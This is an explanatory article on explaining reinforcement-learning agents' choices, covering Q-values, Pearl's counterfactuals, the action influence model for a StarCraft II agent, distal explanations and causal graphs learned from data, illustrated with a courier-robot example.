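# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents with causal models, reward decomposition and reward redistribution

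## How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses, and what an explanation of a choice must say

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and StarCraft II, to control robots and to fine-tune language models. Most of these agents are deep neural networks, and people can't tell from reading a network's weights why it took one action and not another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way of sorting them. Saulières sorts them by whether they explain the agent's behaviour as a whole, one sequence of that behaviour, or one action in one situation.

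Three methods help explain single actions. The action influence model traces what an action causes in the environment, reward decomposition splits the agent's expected score into named parts, and reward redistribution moves a late reward back to the steps that made it more likely. They draw on reinforcement learning theory and the mathematics of cause and effect.

### States, rewards and Q-values

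The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. At every step the agent observes the state and acts, then receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability.

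The agent aims for a high return, which is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode (one run of the task). Many systems discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts for 8.1. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The value of the state, V(s), is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from that state onward.

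For example, a courier robot has only one decision to make. After it receives an order, which it can't refuse, it either charges its battery or leaves at once. Charging gives a reward of −1, and the delivery then succeeds with probability 0.9. Leaving at once gives a reward of 0, and the delivery succeeds with probability 0.5. A successful delivery gives a reward of 10, and a failed one gives −4 because the robot has to be towed. Rewards are not discounted.

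| Action | Immediate reward | Chance of delivery | Return if it delivers | Return if it fails | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 0.9 | 9 | −5 | 7.6 |
| Go at once | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | −4 | 3.0 |

The Q-values are averages over the two endings:

- Q(charge) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 7.6
- Q(go) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.0

Charging gives a return 4.6 higher on average, even though going at once gives a higher return both when the trip succeeds and when it fails. A single trip can't confirm or refute a Q-value, and charging was the right choice even if the robot still needed towing.

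### How estimates become a choice

An agent does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it keeps an estimate for every action and after each step corrects it by a fraction α of the error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action there. If α is 0.1 and the courier's estimate for going at once is 3.0, a failed trip lowers it to 2.3 and a delivery raises it to 3.7. Because the two outcomes are equally common, the estimate fluctuates around 3.0. A deep Q-network replaces the table of estimates with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The trained agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, such an agent has no explicit policy; its policy is implied by the Q-values.

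In an actor-critic agent, the critic estimates expected return, and a separate output, the actor, gives each action its probability. After each step the algorithm computes an error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the courier's actor still charges half of the time, the state in which it decides is worth 5.3, midway between 7.6 for charging and 3.0 for going at once. Charging gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state worth 8.6, so δ is −1 + 8.6 − 5.3 = 2.3 and the actor shifts towards charging. Going at once gives a δ of −2.3 on average. Over many trips the actor should come to charge nearly always. But the actor and critic can disagree at a given moment, since training may have stopped early or the actor may not have learned a distinction that the critic has.

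Explaining a Q-learner's choice by its Q-values therefore means citing the numbers the agent used to choose. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimates shaped the actor during training but play no part in the choice itself. This difference affects the explanation method in *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026), which samples the actions an agent is likely to take several steps ahead. For an actor-critic agent, the method reads the action probabilities directly from the actor. For a Q-learner, it has to construct them by weighting each action by the exponential of its Q-value. For the courier, this gives charging a probability of 0.99 and going at once 0.01, although a robot that always picks the highest Q-value never goes at once.

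Some agents have no learned values. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), actor-critic methods and methods that learn a policy directly dominate in training language models, and some of them estimate an action's worth only from sampled attempts, without a separate value network.

### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

A Q-value is a forecast, but after a failed trip people tend to ask whether the robot would have delivered if it had charged. Answering them requires a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different, which can be worked out with a structural causal model. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) builds such a model from two sets of variables and a set of equations. Each variable inside the model has an equation that determines its value from its causes. The background variables, which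 have no equations, represent everything the model leaves out. They have a probability distribution, and their values determine the values of all the other variables. Intervening on a variable X, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), means replacing its equation with the constant x.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seeing, doing and imagining, and give an example in which seeing is misleading. Doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everyone else, and recovery depends on age as well as treatment. With the example's free parameter set to 0.2, none of the A patients recover and a quarter of the B patients do. But 40% would recover if everybody took A, and only 20% if everybody took B. An agent that tries out actions for itself learns by doing, so it avoids this mistake. Imagining what would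 have happened on one particular occasion requires more than trying out actions.

Pearl's procedure for it has three steps:

- **Abduction:** use what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables.
- **Action:** replace the equation of the variable in question with a constant.
- **Prediction:** run the changed model with the updated background.

In the courier example, the background variable is the difficulty of the trip, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An uncharged robot delivers if the difficulty is below 0.5 and a charged one if it is below 0.9, which reproduces the two success rates. If the robot leaves without charging and fails, the difficulty must have been at least 0.5. Had it charged first, it would have delivered at any difficulty from 0.5 up to 0.9, which is four fifths of the remaining range, so its probability of delivering would have been 0.8. This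 is lower than the 0.9 for charging in general because the failure is evidence of a hard trip.

The figure depends on the invented difficulty scale. If independent accidents determine whether charged and uncharged trips succeed, the failure gives no information about the charged trip, and the answer is 0.9. If charging makes every trip succeed that would have failed, but causes one trip in ten to fail, always one that the robot could have managed uncharged, the answer is 1. All three models give the same success rates, so no number of further trips could show which is correct. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), derived limits on the answer that hold if nothing hidden influences both the choice and the outcome. For the courier, the lower limit is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8 and the upper limit is 1.

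The same problem affects Markov decision processes in general. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) writes such a process as a causal model in which the next state is a function of the current state, the action and a hidden variable, S′ = f(S, A, U), and the policy sets the action, A = π(S). Many choices of f and U fit the same process. Much earlier work fixed one of them, which Lally and colleagues warn can lead to invalid conclusions. They instead compute ranges of counterfactual probabilities and narrow them with assumptions. One assumption is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the imagined case. A charged courier's chance of failure then cannot drop below its usual 0.1, which narrows the range for its chance of success to between 0.8 and 0.9.

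In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) criticizes a tempting shortcut that he says reinforcement-learning researchers take. When an agent fails after taking an action that tends to prevent a reward, they conclude that an action that tends to bring the reward would have brought it this time. This inference is valid when the actions fully determine the reward, but not when the evidence is an average over unmeasured factors. Pearl's extreme example is a bet on a fair coin. Heads and tails are equally good guesses on average, but a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost.

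### What "why did it do that?" can ask about

Someone who sees the courier robot charge its battery might ask why it did so. One possible answer is that charged robots deliver nine times in ten and uncharged robots five times in ten. This is a fact about the environment, and it would be true whatever the robot's network computes, even if the robot had charged by accident.

Another answer is to give the agent's estimates, 7.6 for charging and 3.0 for going. Estimates can be wrong. A robot that trained only on short, easy trips might estimate 9.5 for going at once and set off uncharged. The success rates would show an engineer that this was a bad choice, but the engineer would have to look at the estimates to find out why the robot made it.

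The question may also be which input features the network responded to when it picked the action, and through what internal computation. A Q-network might output 7.6 for charging because of the battery gauge, or because of a warehouse lamp that happened to be on during training whenever charging led to a high return. The Q-values could be identical in both cases, but the robot would behave differently in each if somebody switched off the lamp.

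Counterfactuals about a different action concern how the environment would respond. In the causal model of Lally and colleagues, the policy has its own equation, and the step that changes the action deletes only that equation. The remaining model describes what follows from an action, however the action came about. A counterfactual about the input, such as "Would the robot still have charged if the lamp had been off?", keeps the policy's equation and tests the network. Saulières uses the term "counterfactual explanation" for this second kind, so the word "counterfactual" can refer to either kind of claim.

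### Faithfulness and usefulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the agent's choice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be a convincing explanation that doesn't match how the program made the prediction.

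Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the common test, which is to disturb the features or steps that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. In the courier example, replacing the decision with a coin toss lowers the expected return from 7.6 to 5.3, so an explanation that marks this step as critical scores well. It would score equally well whether the network relied on the gauge or the lamp, because disturbing a step measures how much that step matters for the return. Finding out what the network responded to requires disturbing its inputs. Tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, so the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats faithfulness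 as an open validation problem.

An explanation's usefulness to a person is separate from its faithfulness. A complete printout of a network's weights and the rule for running it would be perfectly faithful but would help almost nobody. Telling a dispatcher that charged robots usually arrive can help them plan the day, even if the network was reacting to the lamp. Researchers measure usefulness by asking people. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey of 31 students who saw videos of Atari games with the influential parts of the picture highlighted.

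### Three methods for one choice

For the courier's decision, an action influence model would trace how charging leads to a full battery and then to a delivery. Reward decomposition would split the two actions' values, 7.6 and 3.0, into charging cost, delivery pay and towing, and compare them part by part. Reward redistribution would credit some of the final pay to the moment of charging, when the chance of delivery rose. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposed all three for explaining an agent that plays the border-control game *Papers, Please*.

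In that game, the player is an immigration officer who checks the documents of people entering a fictitious country. Correct decisions earn the officer a salary, which houses and feeds the officer's family, and illegal entrants offer bribes. Vishwanath and colleagues want an agent that acts rightly for the right reasons, as virtue ethics demands, so they need access to its reasons. They ran no experiment, but they suggest defining a causal model of the game and consider reward redistribution a good fit because the salary arrives only at the end of the day.

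The training plan of Vishwanath and colleagues would complicate any explanation in terms of reward. It adds a penalty for straying from a preset mix of actions, such as one that favours honesty 95% of the time. An agent trained this way might refuse a bribe even when taking it has the higher expected reward, and a breakdown of the reward alone would not include the reason for the refusal. Vishwanath and colleagues still count the plan as an aid to interpretation, since the designers choose the mix.

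## The action influence model: a StarCraft II agent explained by a hand-drawn causal graph

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build a base, train soldiers and try to destroy their opponent. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, trained an agent to play a simplified version with four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training a unit and attacking. To explain its choices, they introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action.

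The model consists of a signature (U, V, R, A) and a set of equations. U contains the background variables, V the variables inside the model, R the possible values of each variable, and A the actions. An ordinary structural causal model has one equation per variable, but here a variable has one for each action (or set of actions) that influences it. For example, the number of units depends on supply depots and barracks only when the agent trains a unit, so the equation units = F(depots, barracks) belongs to that action. The reward variables are the ones with no outgoing arrows.

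The StarCraft II graph has nine variables:

| Action | Arrows start from | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
| Build barracks | Workers | Barracks |
| Train unit | Supply depots, barracks | Number of own units |
| Attack | Number, health and location of own units; enemy location | Destroyed units, destroyed buildings |

### From a drawing to an answer

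The method has three phases. In the first, a person draws the graph, which fixes what can influence what but not by how much.

The second phase runs while the agent trains. The program stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It draws random batches of these records and fits the equations by regression, updating only the equations for the recorded action. A step in which the agent built a supply depot therefore changes only the equation that predicts depots from workers. Madumal and colleagues want equations that are good enough for explanations, not a full simulation of the game, and any regression method can be used to fit them.

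In the third phase, the program answers "why?" and "why not?" questions by following the arrows in the graph. A complete explanation of an action gives the current values of the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables at the end of the causal chain, and all the variables between them. When the agent builds a supply depot, the chain runs from supply depots to the agent's own units, then to destroyed units and buildings.

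Long chains would overwhelm people, so a minimally complete explanation includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables, and the variables just before the rewards. The first gives the immediate reason for the action. The others give its goal, which psychologists have found to be especially important when people explain actions. The supply depot's chain is so short that the explanation includes every variable in it. A contrastive explanation answers a "why not?" question by comparing the chain of the action taken with the chain of the alternative and reporting where they differ.

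### "Why not build barracks?"

Madumal and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that builds a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. For the barracks option, they give a counterfactual state that is identical except that it has 3 supply depots. The program contrasts 1 depot with 3 and fills in a template to produce the answer that a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

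The value of 3 for supply depots does not follow from the paper's definition of a counterfactual state. That definition keeps variables that precede the alternative action at their current values and uses the equations to simulate those that come after it. Workers precede the building of barracks, so their number should stay at 12. Supply depots don't come after barracks in the graph, so their number should stay at 1. The equations should then give new values for barracks, units, destroyed units and destroyed buildings. The example instead changes the number of depots and leaves the barracks and everything after them unchanged.

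The 3 may come from the equation for building depots. The paper says the example needs the "optimal/maximum value" for supply depots, which this equation could provide. Its only input is the number of workers, so it would return a typical number of depots for an agent with 12 workers. This is not the effect of one action, since building one more depot would give 2.

The other remark describes the counterfactual state as the conditions under which the agent would choose barracks. The answer would then mean that an agent with 3 depots would have built barracks. That would be useful to know, but it is a claim about the policy, which none of the model's equations describe.

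*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends the model, restates the definition more loosely as a state that could have come about under the alternative action. The example doesn't fit this definition either, because building barracks would not have produced two more supply depots.

### The courier's answers

A small graph for the courier robot needs the battery level, delivery and towing. The action "charge" has an arrow from the battery level when the order arrives to the level at departure. The action "go" has arrows from the level at departure to delivery and towing, and a robot that charges first still has to go afterwards. If 0 stands for an uncharged battery and 1 for a charged one, regression on many trips would give these equations:

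- Charge: battery at departure = 1
- Go: delivery = 0.5 + 0.4 × battery
- Go: towing = 0.5 − 0.4 × battery

The answer to "Why charge?" is that the robot charged to have a full battery, because its goal is to deliver and to avoid towing. This answer follows the chain from the battery to the two reward variables. A person has to add the word "avoid", because the StarCraft II template always treats more of a reward variable as the goal, which would make towing something to aim for. The graph has no variable for the cost of charging, so the answer leaves it out.

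"Why not go?" has three possible answers, depending on how one reads the method:

- **Following the definitions:** the values for charging come from the current state, in which nothing has happened yet, so delivery and towing are both 0. The values for going come from the equations and are both 0.5. This compares the present with a forecast and gives no reason to charge.
- **Following the barracks example:** the program contrasts the current battery level of 0 with the desired level of 1. The answer is that the battery is empty and should be full.
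- **Forecasting both options:** charging gives a 0.9 chance of delivery and a 0.1 chance of towing, and going at once gives 0.5 for each.

A dispatcher would probably want the forecasts for both options. But even these don't show that charging is better, because the model doesn't compare the benefit of charging with its cost. If charging cost 10 instead of 1, its Q-value would fall from 7.6 to −1.4, below the 3.0 for going at once, but the forecasts would be the same.

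### Guessing the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues first tested the model without people by having a program use its equations to guess what trained agents would do next. They reasoned that a model that can't predict the agent would be no use to a person either. The program predicts the next value of each variable from its equation and calculates the difference from the current value. It then guesses the action associated with the equation that gives the largest difference.

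This procedure assumes that the agent tries to follow the best policy and that the best action is the one that changes a variable the most. Madumal and colleagues call the procedure an approximation. It doesn't use rewards or Q-values, and it doesn't account for whether a change is good or bad.

For the uncharged courier, charging would change the battery by 1, while going would change delivery and towing by 0.5 each, so the program correctly predicts that the robot will charge. It would still predict charging, wrongly, if charging cost 10 and the robot had learned to go immediately. The prediction also depends on the units. If the records listed the pay for a delivery (10) rather than just whether the robot delivered, going would change that variable by 5, and the program would predict "go".

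The test covered StarCraft II and five standard benchmarks, each with an agent trained by a different algorithm. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses over 100 episodes with three kinds of regression. The last column shows the results of the decision tree in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The tree learns directly from the agent's choices.

| Domain | Linear regression | Regression tree | Neural network | Tree fitted to the agent's choices |
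|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| MountainCar | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 88.7 |
| Taxi | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |
| LunarLander | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.4 |

Linear regression did about as well as the neural network in most domains and trained much faster (0.144 seconds against 3.33 in StarCraft II). Madumal and colleagues attribute the high score in StarCraft II to the game's clear causal structure. The score was lowest, at about 57%, in BipedalWalker, which simulates a two-legged robot. The robot's actions are continuous motor commands, but the model assumes a finite list of actions.

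Madumal and colleagues don't compare these percentages with a simple baseline, such as always guessing the agent's most common action, which makes them hard to judge. If an agent attacks nine times in ten, always guessing "attack" is right 90% of the time.

### The study with 120 people

Few researchers at the time tested their explanations on users. Puiutta and Veith (2020) selected thirteen methods for their survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and found that only five, including the action influence model, came with an evaluation of how satisfying or useful they were to people.

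Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through the crowd-working site Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into four equal groups. The first group only watched videos of the agent. The second also received "relevant variable" explanations, an older kind that states that an action is likely to increase some variable. The third received explanations from the action influence model, and the fourth received a more detailed version whose graph included the game's smallest individual actions.

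Participants first learned to recognize the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips, and those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. The reply was a sentence and the relevant part of the graph. Afterwards, all participants watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so the maximum was 16.

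| Condition | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed action influence model | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

People given the standard version scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given relevant variables (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed version did not differ significantly from those in any other condition. People without explanations scored barely above 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the averages barely changed. On that scoring, people with the standard explanations predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly, and people without explanations about 4.2.

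The gain is real but modest, and the study can't show that the causal chains produced it, because the action influence explanations also stated the agent's goal and answered "why not?" questions, which the relevant-variable explanations did not. In half of the clips, participants could predict the agent's behaviour from a chain they had already seen. They did slightly worse on the other half, which required them to combine chains.

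Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. They scored the action influence model's explanations higher than the relevant-variable explanations for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but not significantly higher for understanding. The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the agent, which participants rated by how confident they were in it and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent may be an untrustworthy StarCraft II player. If the agent played badly, a good explanation should not have raised trust in it.

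### The policy is missing

The model's definitions don't include the agent's policy. Once a person has drawn the graph and the program has fitted the equations, the answer to "Why build a supply depot?" depends only on the current state. In the StarCraft II graph, all four actions lead to destroyed units and buildings, so the model would produce equally fluent reasons for the actions of an agent that chose them at random.

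The forecasts are incomplete for the same reason. A new supply depot leads to destroyed buildings only if the agent later trains units and attacks with them. The chain assumes these actions will happen, but whether they do depends on the policy.

Madumal and colleagues intended to explain behaviour through the effects of actions, and their study shows that this can help people predict what an agent will do. A well-trained agent mostly does what works, so someone who understands what works in StarCraft II can often guess its next move. The approach helps least when the agent makes a mistake, which is when an engineer most needs an explanation. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* states that the equations describe the environment, so they can explain why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it.

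### Distal explanations

The remedy in that paper has two parts. The first is a decision tree that imitates the agent. The program trains the tree on state-action pairs recorded while the agent learns, and limits the number of leaves to the number of actions so that people can read it. To explain an action, the program lists the variables on the tree's path to that action and removes any that are not in the action's causal chain.

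The tree gives "why not?" questions a clearer meaning. In one StarCraft II example, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a supply depot, and the tree checks whether the number of barracks is above 2. The program lowers the number to 1.99, just below that threshold, and the tree chooses to build barracks instead. The answer contrasts the actual 3 with this 1.99. This is a counterfactual about the input to the policy, or at least to the tree that imitates it.

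The second part came from a study of how people explain agents. Thirty participants watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations. They most often mentioned actions and features of the game, followed by the agent's later actions. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, rain from a storm can enable ice to form, and the ice then causes an accident. For the courier, charging enables a long trip, and the trip leads to the pay.

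The researchers call the later action the distal action and trained a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to predict it from the agent's previous states and actions. In their example, the agent trains a marine (a soldier). The action influence model's explanation is that this gives the agent more units, which helps it destroy units and buildings. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training a marine enables an attack.

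The tree predicted the agents better than the structural equations did in all six domains (see the last column of the table of guesses), but it is still an imitation. In LunarLander its choice differed from the agent's more than a quarter of the time, and then it can't give the agent's reason. Even when the choices match, the reasons may differ. For example, if the warehouse lamp was on whenever the courier's battery was low, a tree that checks the battery gauge could match a network that responds to the lamp.

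The researchers then tested distal explanations on 90 people. Each person saw three StarCraft II scenarios: one with no explanation, one with explanations from the action influence model, and one with distal explanations. In the adversarial and rescue scenarios, participants predicted the agent's next action. In the collaborative scenario, they helped the agent build a series of structures and chose their own next action. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

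| Scenario | No explanation | Action influence model | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38 | 50–53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 |

The paper gives two slightly different figures for the action influence model in the adversarial scenario. Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the action influence model only in the collaborative one. The researchers leave the reason for the large gain there to further research. Distal explanations may help because they name an action that the current action makes possible, which is close to what a partner needs to know when deciding what to do next.

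The results are less favourable to the original model than those of the first study. Its explanations did significantly better than no explanation only in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.019), and even that difference fell just short of significance in a second statistical test (p = 0.056).

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, make the action a variable in the causal model with its own equation, whereas Madumal and colleagues make it a label on an arrow. Wang and colleagues can then change one feature of the state slightly and calculate how much the action changes. In their illustration of an agent that waters crops, humidity has an importance of 0.8 for the amount of water, and crop weight and radiation have 0.1 each. However, they also fit the action's equation to recorded behaviour, so, like the decision tree, it may differ from the network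 it describes.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) goes further and models the computation that produces the policy. Its graph includes variables for whether the policy picks a given action in a given state. This addresses the agent's reasoning more directly, but the method starts from a Markov decision process with known components, which a program solves for the best policy. The StarCraft II agent had no such description of the game and learned by trial and error.

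### Forecasts or counterfactuals?

Madumal and colleagues call their alternative states counterfactual, but they skip abduction, the step in Pearl's procedure that updates the background variables to fit what happened. They set all the variables in the model to their current values, which they say makes the background variables irrelevant, and then run the equations forward. This works for describing the present state, but what happens next may also depend on hidden circumstances, such as an enemy army the agent can't see.

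Whether the omission matters depends on whether somebody asks the question before or after seeing the outcome. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) distinguishes "what-if" questions, about what would happen if the agent took a different action, from "hindsight" questions, about what would have happened if it had taken a different action, given what actually happened. Conditional probabilities are enough to answer a what-if question if no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and its result, which is generally true when an agent learns from its own actions. They aren't enough to answer a hindsight question, even for such an agent.

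If someone asks "Why not go?" while the courier robot is still deciding, that is a what-if question. A forecast is the right answer, because there is no outcome yet from which to infer how hard the trip will be. If the robot leaves uncharged and fails, "Would it have delivered if it had charged?" is a hindsight question. The equations still give 0.9, whereas Pearl's procedure gave 0.8 when the difficulty of the trip was the only background variable.

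*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) models the decision process of several agents as a structural causal model, because assigning blame among them requires answering hindsight questions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a simulated alternative without a sound abduction step as "conditional generation with causal language attached". By this standard, the action influence model produces forecasts, not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. Its forecasts can be used to compare two options before the agent acts, but not to determine whether a different move would have won a battle the agent has already lost.

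Adding the missing step is not enough if the causal model is wrong. Wang and colleagues do infer the background variables. They assume that each variable equals a function of its causes plus a hidden amount, which they find by subtracting the prediction from the observed value. This is reasonable for quantities such as humidity. For the courier's failed trip, the equation predicts 0.5 deliveries and the result was 0, so the hidden amount is −0.5. A charged robot would then have made 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 deliveries. As a probability, this is far below Tian and Pearl's lower limit of 0.8, because adding a hidden amount doesn't suit an outcome that is either yes or no.

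Even a forecast can be wrong if the graph leaves out a common cause. The nine variables in the StarCraft II graph do not include minerals, the game's main currency. Players with more minerals can buy more supply depots and more units, so regression may attribute some of the extra units to the depots when they were due to the minerals. Bareinboim and colleagues' example of the two treatments, in which the patients' age distorts the recovery rates, involves the same mistake.

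Madumal and colleagues argue that people can easily specify the arrows' directions by hand and check them against data, but they list the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also relies on hand-drawn graphs. It warns that drawing them may become infeasible in larger domains and proposes learning them while the agent trains.

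## Causal graphs learned from data: a causal world model and the MicroRTS study

Drawing a causal graph by hand requires someone who already understands the environment. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) instead use a program to infer the graph's arrows from the agent's recorded experience, a task known as causal discovery. Their program also handles continuous actions, such as an engine's throttle setting, which don't fit the action influence model's finite list of actions.

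People still choose the variables. In Build-Marine, a StarCraft II exercise used as one test, the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible and earns a reward of 1 for each. Yu and colleagues reduced the game's hundreds of variables to six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the money available, and the game time. Including money lets the program avoid crediting supply depots with units that the agent's money paid for.

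### Finding the arrows

In this model, arrows run only from the current state and action to the next state. For each pair of an input and an output, the program runs a conditional independence test, which checks whether the input still helps to predict the output when all the other inputs stay the same. If it does, the program draws an arrow from the input to the output.

Holding the other inputs fixed removes many misleading correlations. Suppose the warehouse lamp is usually on when the courier robot's battery is low, so the lamp predicts towing. Among trips with the same battery level and action, the lamp doesn't help predict towing, so the program draws no arrow from it. If the lamp were on exactly when the battery was low, neither variable would improve the prediction once the other was known, and the program would draw no arrow from either. Yu and colleagues rule out such coincidences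 with an assumption called causal faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations.

The tests produce one graph for all actions, but an action influence model needs different arrows for different actions. Splitting the records by action would leave little data for each one, and it would be impossible with infinitely many throttle settings. Yu and colleagues instead train a small network for each output, which gives every state variable i with an arrow to that output a weight:

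α_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ_j exp(k_j · q))

Here k_i is a list of numbers that the network learns for variable i, and q is a list that it computes from the action. The rest of the weight goes to the action itself, so the weights add up to 1. If a variable's weight is above a chosen threshold, its arrow applies under that action. The result is an action influence model learned from data instead of drawn by hand.

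### From the arrows to a chain

To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps, using the agent's policy to choose every action after the first. It then keeps the paths through the graph that lead to a reward. Unlike the chains in the hand-drawn model, these paths depend on what the agent would do after the first action. For a "why not?" question, the program simulates again with the alternative first action and reports the differences, so the courier's dispatcher would get a forecast for each option.

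In one Build-Marine example, the agent increases its supply depots from 7 to 11. Over the next few steps, its barracks increase from 1 to 6 and its marines from 0 to 6. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent builds depots so that it can build barracks and supply its marines. But the game requires only one depot before a player can build barracks, and this agent already had seven. The weights depend on the action and not on the state, so the program draws the arrow from depots to barracks even when more depots don't affect whether the agent can build barracks. A second simulation without the new depots could show whether the marines needed them.

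### Accuracy, and training with the same model

Yu and colleagues checked the arrows against a known answer by building an environment with five state variables, four actions and many misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the causal relationships correctly. Splitting the data by action achieved 97.0%, and using the weights without the independence tests achieved 90.0%. If these scores count all 100 possible arrows, they are less impressive than they look, because only 26 of those arrows are real and a program that drew none would score 74%.

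The tests also made a difference in Build-Marine. Without them, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots after the agent builds some. The agent always has more depots later in the game, so the explanation would have been that game time caused the increase.

Yu and colleagues also used the model to train agents on simulated steps as well as real ones. In four tasks, these agents did almost as well as agents trained with denser networks that use every variable. Compared with agents trained without a model, they learned faster in Cartpole and in Lunar Lander with discrete actions, and reached higher returns in Build-Marine. Their returns were similar in Lunar Lander with continuous actions.

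According to Yu and colleagues, explanations are more faithful when they come from the model that trained the agent. A mistake in the Build-Marine graph gives this argument some support. The graph has no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals in StarCraft II. Yu and colleagues think the agent rarely tried building more workers, so the data didn't reveal the connection. An agent that practises in simulated games where extra workers bring in no extra money has little reason to build them, so the missing arrow may help to explain its behaviour.

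However, the policy is a separate network that doesn't use the causal model when it picks an action, just as an actor doesn't use its critic. Yu and colleagues did not test their explanations on people.

### CausalXRL and games with many units

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) make two criticisms of action influence models. The first is that in games where a player commands many units at once, many arrows follow directly from the rules, because each type of unit can do only a few things. For example, when attacking units are destroying the enemy's base, an arrow from those units to the base adds nothing to what a viewer can already see.

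The other criticism is that independence tests take too long. Zhang and colleagues give the tests' worst-case running time as proportional to n^(k+2), where n is the number of variables and k is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph. Their own method's running time grows with n². With 14 variables and k = 3, these are 537,824 and 196. The criticism applies to standard discovery algorithms such as PC and FCI, which search through sets of neighbours, but not to Yu and colleagues' method, which tests each pair only once. Its running time grows with n³ for a given amount of data.

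Zhang and colleagues developed CausalXRL for MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid. Its variables are features chosen by experts, such as the number of Heavy units (strong close-range fighters) or Ranged units (which shoot from a distance) on each side. The paper describes a procedure in which experts propose features separately, argue about them while looking at replays, and vote.

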